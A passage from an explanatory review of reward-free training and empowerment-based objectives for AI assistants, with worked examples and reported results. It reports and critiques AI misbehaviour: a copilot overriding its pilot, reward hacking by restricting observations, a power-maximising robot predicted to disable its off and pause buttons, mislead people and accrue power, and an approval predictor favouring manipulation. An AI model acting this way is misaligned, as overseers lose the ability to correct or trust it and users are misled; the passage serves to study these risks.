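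Another follow-up, *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026), trained agents to reach goals by using contrastive scores in place of rewards in PPO. This method matched or beat PPO with hand-made dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks, so those 12 didn't need a hand-made dense reward, but it did worse on the other six. It clearly beat earlier contrastive methods on 14 of the 18 tasks.

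### Exploring before anyone chooses a goal

A designer may want an agent to learn about its environment before deciding what it should do there. The reward-free exploration of Jin and colleagues separates the two:

1. For each state, the agent trains on a temporary reward for reaching that state, and keeps the policies that get there.
2. It picks among these policies at random, acts, and records what follows each action.
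3. From the records, it estimates the probability of every next state.
4. When the designer supplies a reward, the agent computes a good policy from these estimates without acting again.

The temporary rewards only help the agent reach different states, and the designer does not have to write them. The agent can ignore states that every policy would reach very rarely, because they add very little to any policy's total reward. It needs good estimates only for the other states.

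This takes on the order of $S^{2}A/\epsilon^{2}$ rollouts, times a power of the task's length, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and a tolerated shortfall $\epsilon$. The second factor of $S$ arises because each of the $SA$ combinations of state and action can lead to any of $S$ next states. An agent that already knows its reward needs fewer rollouts, because it only has to learn how good the next state will be on average, which is one number for each combination. It can ignore differences between next states that are equally good. Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same $S^2A/\epsilon^2$, so no method can avoid the extra rollouts in general.

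For a thousand states, ten actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a billion, before accounting for the length of the task. A control panel with 20 on-off switches has about a million states. If each action flips one switch, the formula gives about two million billion, and every further switch roughly quadruples it. A web page or a partly written proof has far more possible states than the panel, so an agent would never visit most of them.

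The bound assumes that learning about one state reveals nothing about another. Real environments are usually more regular. For example, each switch on a panel may control a separate lamp. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* uses such regularities, so the amount of exploration needed depends on how complicated the possible patterns are and not directly on the number of states. This makes large problems more manageable only if the designer has chosen a set of patterns that fits the environment.

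An agent that explores everything will also try to reach states that nobody would want. In a simulation, it can crash a car to find out what happens and then start again, but an agent that edits the genes of wild organisms or runs a company's network can't start over. People could rule out dangerous actions beforehand only if they knew which ones were dangerous.

### Naming a result that nobody has seen

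All these methods teach an agent what its actions do, but someone still has to choose among the results. This was easy in the goal-reaching experiments, where the goal was a place for a block, a point on the floor or zero enemy health. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear how to express some tasks as goals, and that two descriptions of the same task can lead to different learning.

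Liu and colleagues suggest that a chemist could give an agent a molecule as its goal. This works if the chemist knows which molecule to make but not how to make it. But a chemist who wants to cure a disease often doesn't know which molecule would work, and finding it may be the superhuman part of the task. Similarly, a mathematician who already had the finished proof to use as a goal would not need the agent.

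The user could instead name a property of the result, such as "the proof checker accepts this file". The agent then needs a way to test for the property, so the method works only where a verifier or a reliable measurement exists. The agent may also lose its ability to learn from failures. Enemy health in StarCraft takes many values, so the critic can learn something about how to reach zero from an attempt that lowers health from 300 to 200. A proof checker gives only two results, and every attempt before the first success ends in "rejected". Until then, true and random pairs look the same, so the critic cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one.

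Including the text of the proof in the goal would give the critic more to learn from, but would bring back the problem of having to know that text. Counting the remaining unproved steps would give a range of values, but an agent could reduce the count by merging several steps into one that is just as hard. Choosing a good measure of progress is much the same problem as designing partial credit.

A goal also omits whatever its author did not think of. The first version of the survival method trained a humanoid to reach its target as quickly as possible. It always succeeded by that definition, but it lunged at full speed and fell over on arrival. The researchers then required it to stay at the target for 32 consecutive steps, and with that change it spent nearly 600 of 1,000 steps there. They could fix the goal because the fall was easy to see. If an agent redesigned an ecosystem to reach a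 target number of birds, people might not notice the other changes for decades.

Specifying the entire state would close such gaps only if someone knew what every part of it should be. It would also rule out good results that differ from the specification in unimportant ways, such as a flight booking with a different reference number.

Knowing the consequences of actions could still make human judgement more useful. An ecologist who cannot tell whether a gene edit is wise might still judge a forecast of the forest in 30 years. But the forecast would need to be accurate for an action nobody has tried, and the successes so far come mostly from simulators where an agent can fail thousands of times. It would also need to include whatever the ecologist cares about, in a form people can understand. If people cannot specify a goal even with such help, a designer could train the agent to increase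 their empowerment, so that they can pursue whatever they later decide they want.

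## Alignment objectives that contain no task reward

An assistant can help a person without knowing what they want. For example, if it unlocks the doors in a building, the person can reach whichever room they were heading for. Several proposed objectives apply this idea by training an assistant to increase what people are able to do. These objectives need no scores from judges and no estimate of people's aims, which inverse RL has to infer from behaviour. Even if such an objective is safer than a task reward, it may not produce superhuman skill, because a harmless assistant could still be no better at the task than its user.

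### Measuring influence in bits

To measure how strongly a person's actions determine what happens later, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use the standard definition of empowerment, which comes from information theory. It treats the world as a communication channel that carries information from the person's actions $a$ to a later state $s'$. Empowerment in state $s$ is the capacity of this channel:

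$$\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(a;s'\mid s),\qquad I(a;s'\mid s)=H(s'\mid s)-H(s'\mid a,s).$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions.

Suppose a person presses one of four buttons with equal probability, and each button opens a different room. Before the press there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which room the person will enter, and afterwards there is none, so the mutual information between button and room is 2 bits. If the fourth room is locked and two buttons lead to the third, the rooms have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant that unlocks the fourth room, so that each button leads to a different room again, restores it to 2 bits. If every button sent the person to a random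 room, the mutual information would be 0 bits, because the choice of button would make no difference.

In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot does not increase a person's empowerment by opening a door that is too small for them, or a second door to a place they can already reach.

Channel capacity measures potential influence, so it doesn't depend on the person's habits. With only three rooms open, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, because the person could choose buttons so that the three rooms were equally likely. *Effective empowerment* uses the person's actual behaviour, which gives 1.5 bits in this case. Someone who always presses the first button has an effective empowerment of zero, even if all four rooms are open.

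### Learning the quantity from experience

Myers, Ellis and their co-authors introduced effective empowerment as a training objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. For a person with policy $\pi_H$ and an assistant with policy $\pi_R$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,I(a_t^{H};s^{+}\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $a_t^H$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. Because of the sum, the assistant gains from actions that give the person more influence in future as well as now.

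The method estimates this quantity by contrastive learning, which also trains agents to reach goals. It learns two scores for each later state. One depends on the person's action and the assistant's action $a^R$, and the other on the assistant's action alone. Up to a constant, the difference between them is

$$r=\log\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s,a^{H},a^{R})}{P(s^{+}\mid s,a^{R})}.$$

When four buttons each lead to a different room, pressing the first button always leads to the first room, but only a quarter of all presses lead there. The ratio of these two probabilities is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. If two of the buttons lead to the same room, the ratio for those two is 2, which gives 1 bit, and the average over all four buttons is 1.5 bits. An RL algorithm then trains the assistant to maximize this average.

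Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and the reward that a person earns. Let $J$ be that reward, averaged over the aims the person might have, and let $\beta$ measure how reliably the person chooses better actions. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad J\ge\frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}.$$

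Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the minimum possible average reward. The actual average could still fall, as long as it stayed above the minimum.

The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state, and that their possible aims are spread uniformly over those states. The second assumption is hard to accept for real people, who care far more about their health than about the arrangement of gravel on a path. Because the theorem concerns an average over possible aims, an assistant can do well by serving aims that hardly anybody has.

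### Results with simulated people

In the first test, a simulated person had to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as AvE, an older method by Du and colleagues. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method clearly did better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test used the cooking game Overcooked. A policy trained by behavioural cloning stood in for the human cook, and the assistant could pass ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

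| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison because the other methods rarely beat it. The empowerment assistant improved on it by 21% to 40%. In Coordination Ring, the empowerment assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second one, even though another pot was nearly full.

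Inferring the person's goal can work better than maximising empowerment if the list of candidate goals includes the true one. Du and colleagues placed four blocks around a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant that chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. An assistant that maximised empowerment also always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps. When the true goal was missing from the list, the assistant that inferred goals succeeded only 55% of the time. In the failures, it put a block on top of the true goal, and the person then stood beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues.

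Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people, and it needs to see every action the person takes. They also warn of reward hacking if an assistant can restrict its own observations, because its estimate of the person's influence depends on what it sees. An assistant trained without a task reward can therefore still optimise a flawed measure.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

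Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Such assistants often write a long block based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants, which the programmer then has to repair. The Empower algorithm trains an assistant to write only what is predictable and stop when there is a decision to make:

1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
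2. Have a language model estimate how likely each following token is, given only the code so far.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Fine-tune the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code so far and $\hat\pi$ is the model that estimates the probabilities, the length of the continuation is

$$i^{*}=\max\big\{i:\,-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\big\}.$$

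With $\eta=0.32$, the continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 50%. The first four have a joint probability of 83%, and adding the fifth lowers this to 41%. The assistant therefore learns to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

The link with empowerment is an upper bound, since a person's next token cannot carry more information about the future than the entropy of that token. Writing a predictable token therefore gives them little influence, but an unpredictable one may also give them little. For example, the name of a variable may be hard to guess and make no difference to what the program does.

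Empower is reward-free in the strict sense because it uses imitation learning on selected pieces of text and does not maximise an estimate of the programmer's influence. This makes it less exposed to reward hacking than the Overcooked assistant, but its results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an agent maximises empowerment directly.

Eighteen people tested the assistant in a double-blind study. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One was a Llama model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without this training, limited to 20-token suggestions.

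| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 of the 18 people, a result that chance alone would produce about 1.5% of the time. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher, although people still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions. They accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's advantage was mostly fewer interruptions and less repair work. More people rated Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant. These measures don't show whether people solved more problems.

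Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems and report that it raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The figures below compare Empower with the untrained assistant and with one fine-tuned to write the next 20 tokens.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Empower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 17.0% | 9.7% | 28.2% |
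| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 16.7% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 16.1% | 14.5% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 6.4% | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 9.2% | 8.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 8.6% | 8.8% | 17.0% |

Only the first row shows a gain close to 192%. In that row, fine-tuning had made the assistant much worse than the untrained model, and Empower's gain over the untrained model was 66%. Empower still had the highest success rate in all six comparisons. But the tables have no row for a programmer working alone, so part of the gain may come from the assistant interfering less with the programmer. The conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* keeps the human study figures in its abstract but omits the 192%.

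### When people want fewer options

An assistant that maximises a person's options can prevent the person from using any of them. Du and colleagues saw this in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They trained a copilot that could see the spacecraft but not the flags. Its reward combined successful landing with an estimate of empowerment, based on how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random continuations.

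With a small weight of 0.001 on the empowerment term, the copilot steadied the craft. Twenty people using it landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% with a copilot trained on the landing reward alone. When the weight was too large, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

Defenders of empowerment reply that a copilot that looked further ahead should help the pilot land, because a hovering craft eventually runs out of fuel and crashes, which ends the pilot's influence for good. This is a reasonable answer for the game, but some choices permanently reduce a person's options, however far ahead the assistant looks. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday, a choice nobody would want an assistant to obstruct.

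Effective empowerment does not solve this, because a person who has made up their mind acts predictably and so scores low. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. An assistant could keep options open while a person is undecided and help with the goal once they commit. But it would then have to infer when the person has committed and to what, and empowerment was meant to avoid that kind of inference.

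### Influence over things that do not matter

A person can have a lot of influence and still get nothing they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) separates three quantities. Empowerment measures how much a person could affect, and attainment measures how often they would reach each goal if they pursued it. *Goal revelation* lies between the two and measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

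Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and the observer considers each equally likely. Three control panels show how the quantities come apart:

| Control panel | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each opening the room on its label | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Ten light switches, with all four rooms locked | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Four buttons, each opening a different wrong room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

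An assistant that maximised empowerment would choose the light switches, which allow 1,024 patterns of light. The person's choice of pattern would reveal nothing about which room they want, because that goal gives them no reason to prefer one pattern. An assistant that maximised revelation could not tell the working buttons from the miswired ones. A person would soon learn the new wiring, unless the assistant connected the buttons to the rooms through a code too complicated to work out.

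Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the quantities always come in the same order:

$$B(s)\ \le\ I(G;\xi\mid s)\ \le\ I(A\to\xi\mid s)\ \le\ \mathcal{E}(s).$$

Here $G$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the sequence of states, and $B(s)$ is a minimum that rises with attainment. The third quantity is the information that the person's actual actions $A$ pass to the states. It is at least as large as goal revelation because the goal affects the world only through those actions. It cannot exceed empowerment, which is calculated for the most informative behaviour possible.

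The first inequality holds because people who usually get what they pursue reveal their goals by getting them. If the person enters the room they want 90% of the time, an observer who assumes they wanted the room they entered is right 90% of the time. Fano's inequality then implies that goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. No similar bound holds in the other direction, so only high attainment guarantees that the other quantities are high.

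Such mismatches were common even in simulations of random environments, where the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't recommend any of the three as a safe objective by itself. They suggest using attainment to monitor an existing assistant, by checking its records to see whether people reach their goals more often than they would by chance.

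### Whose power counts

Helping one person can reduce another's power. For example, an assistant that reserves every good meeting room for a manager gives the manager more options and the manager's colleagues fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in simulated grids where a user and a bystander walk to changing goals and boxes can block their way. They trained an assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment by moving boxes, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

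The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective ignored these losses but gave it no reason to cause them. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same grids, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The grids were small and the bystander never learned to respond, so the percentages are not estimates for real settings such as an office or a hospital.

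If the objective counts everyone's empowerment, designers must decide how to weigh one person's power against another's. Choosing a single beneficiary could let that person use the agent against others. Myers and colleagues point out that changing one sign in their objective would train an agent to minimise someone's empowerment, such as a political opponent's.

### Softly maximising everyone's power

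*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that addresses several of these complaints. It counts the goals that people across a whole population could reach, instead of bits of influence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, criticises channel capacity for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they attain their goals, and how to combine the power of several people.

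For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, the robot estimates the probability $V_h(s,g)$ that the person would reach the goal if they tried. The person's power is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

With $\zeta=2$, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone who can pursue any of four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has $\log_2(4\times0.25)=0$ bits. The exponent therefore favours reliable choices over many risky ones.

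The robot then combines everyone's power into one number:

$$U(s)=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta},\qquad \eta>1.$$

A smaller sum is better, and people with little power contribute most to it. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is $0.5+0.5=1$. Taking away one person's last choice raises their term to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly because it protects people from losing their last choice in this way.

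The protection is weaker in a larger group. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If one loses all choice (0 bits) and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to $1+0.125+0.125=1.25$, which counts as an improvement. In a large population, small gains for many people could outweigh a few people losing all choice.

"Softly" means that the robot usually, but not always, picks the action it rates best. It chooses each action with probability proportional to $(-Q(s,a))^{-\beta_r}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's long-term value, a negative number. For two actions with values of −1 and −2 and $\beta_r=5$, the robot picks the better one 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham hope that this randomness limits the damage if the formula misses some important aspect of power.

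In simple situations, such a robot would ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, where the person makes errors 10% of the time, it would ask twice. It would also avoid offering too many choices, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. With a moderate level of rationality ($\beta_h=2$) and $\zeta=2$, the best menu has about six items.

Other predictions are less reassuring. The robot might disable a button that destroys it, since a destroyed robot can no longer help anyone. If it judged itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that would help them coordinate. It might also make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it serves.

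Heitzig and Potham reply that these things would happen only when they increased total human power, so it is not clear that they are bad. This reply depends on the robot estimating that power correctly. People most need a pause button when a robot overestimates how helpful it is, which is also when this robot would be least likely to leave the button working. The estimate also relies on a model of people's habits, errors and expectations, and they acknowledge that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

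Heitzig and Potham ran only one experiment, in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but it doesn't test the worrying predictions. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

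### Predicting what people will approve of in hindsight

A proposal on an online forum for "reward-free agents" does not use power at all. It trains a model to answer questions, and then asks which action people will judge in hindsight to have been best:

1. Train a model to predict human text, along with the answers to questions that nobody could answer when they were asked, such as the temperature four months later.
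2. Fine-tune it on general questions and answers by ordinary supervised learning.
3. Describe the situation and the user's values, ask for the best action, and carry out the answer.
4. When the results are known, decide which action would have been best and add that to the training data.

"Reward-free" means that no stage of training maximises a score, although people's judgements still serve as training examples. The proposal's author argues that this removes the incentive for reward hacking. Supervised learning only adjusts a model to match answers already in the data, so it does not reward the model for changing the world to make its answers come true.

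The author suggests checking this by asking the model whether the next card will be a heart. If the model answers "yes", the experimenter will put down the queen of hearts, and if it answers "no", a random card. "Yes" is certain to be right, while "no" is right 75% of the time, so a model that picks answers in order to be right should say "yes". The author expects a pure predictor to say "no". But a pure predictor that expected itself to say "yes" would also predict a heart, so a "yes" would not prove that the model was trying to influence anything.

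A verdict given in hindsight takes an action's results into account, as Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards do, and a model that predicts the verdict could anticipate those results. But the model would still be predicting a fallible opinion, because people don't see what the alternatives would have led to, and some harms appear only after the verdict.

Manipulation also remains possible. Suppose one action would serve the user well and have a 70% chance of later approval, while another would mislead the user and have a 95% chance. A model that accurately predicts approval will rank the misleading action higher, even if the model has no goals of its own. The agent as a whole still selects whichever action people are most likely to approve, much as it would if it maximised a perfect model of their ratings.

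Such cases are an acknowledged problem, and the proposed fix is to add examples in which the honest action is the right answer. A jury made up of a person and earlier versions of the model would reject suspicious examples. This should catch occasional errors, but the jurors share much of their training and could share its blind spots. Step 4 also makes actions more likely when people approve of them afterwards, so over many rounds it would have an effect similar to a reward's.

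The proposal may still be safer than ordinary RL, because a single round of supervised learning gives an agent less practice at exploiting its judges. This claim rests on an argument about training rather than on experiments. The proposal also depends on two techniques that the author says nobody has publicly worked out. One would let the model keep learning from new experience, and the other would focus its learning on the question at hand without a reward.

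### Where superhuman skill would come from

None of these objectives defines success at a particular task, so superhuman skill would have to come as a by-product. An agent trained by RL to maximise people's power could in principle develop such skill. The grid robot learned to use the key by trial and error, and a far more capable robot would have a reason to find new medicines, since healthy people can pursue more goals.

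However, the signal is weak for any specific problem. If an assistant could give a mathematician a file containing a valid proof of an unsolved conjecture, mutual information would count that file as one more distinguishable outcome, just as it would a file of nonsense. A measure based on attainment could include "has a valid proof" among the mathematician's possible goals, but like the goal-reaching agents, it would need a verifier, which a developer could use directly as the reward.

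Empower is even less likely to produce superhuman skill, because it trains an assistant to write text that another model can already predict. It may give a programmer more time for difficult decisions, but the programmer still has to make them. A hindsight predictor could learn from events to forecast better than any person, and a good forecaster could compare possible plans. The predictor would still need a way to devise plans that nobody had thought of, and people would have to recognise afterwards that those plans were better.

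In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-billion-parameter model to promote "collective agency", a broad objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The model scored its own answers, and GRPO reinforced the better ones, so the method is not reward-free. GPT-4.1 judged that the trained model's answers reflected the objective better than the original's in 87.2% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent. Accuracy on AIME problems stayed at 34.4%, and scores on science questions and instruction-following barely changed. The researchers aimed only to preserve these abilities.

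A developer could instead train the skill with a task reward and use empowerment to shape how the agent helps. The lunar-lander copilot was trained this way, with a reward for landing and a small empowerment term that made the craft easier for the pilot to control.
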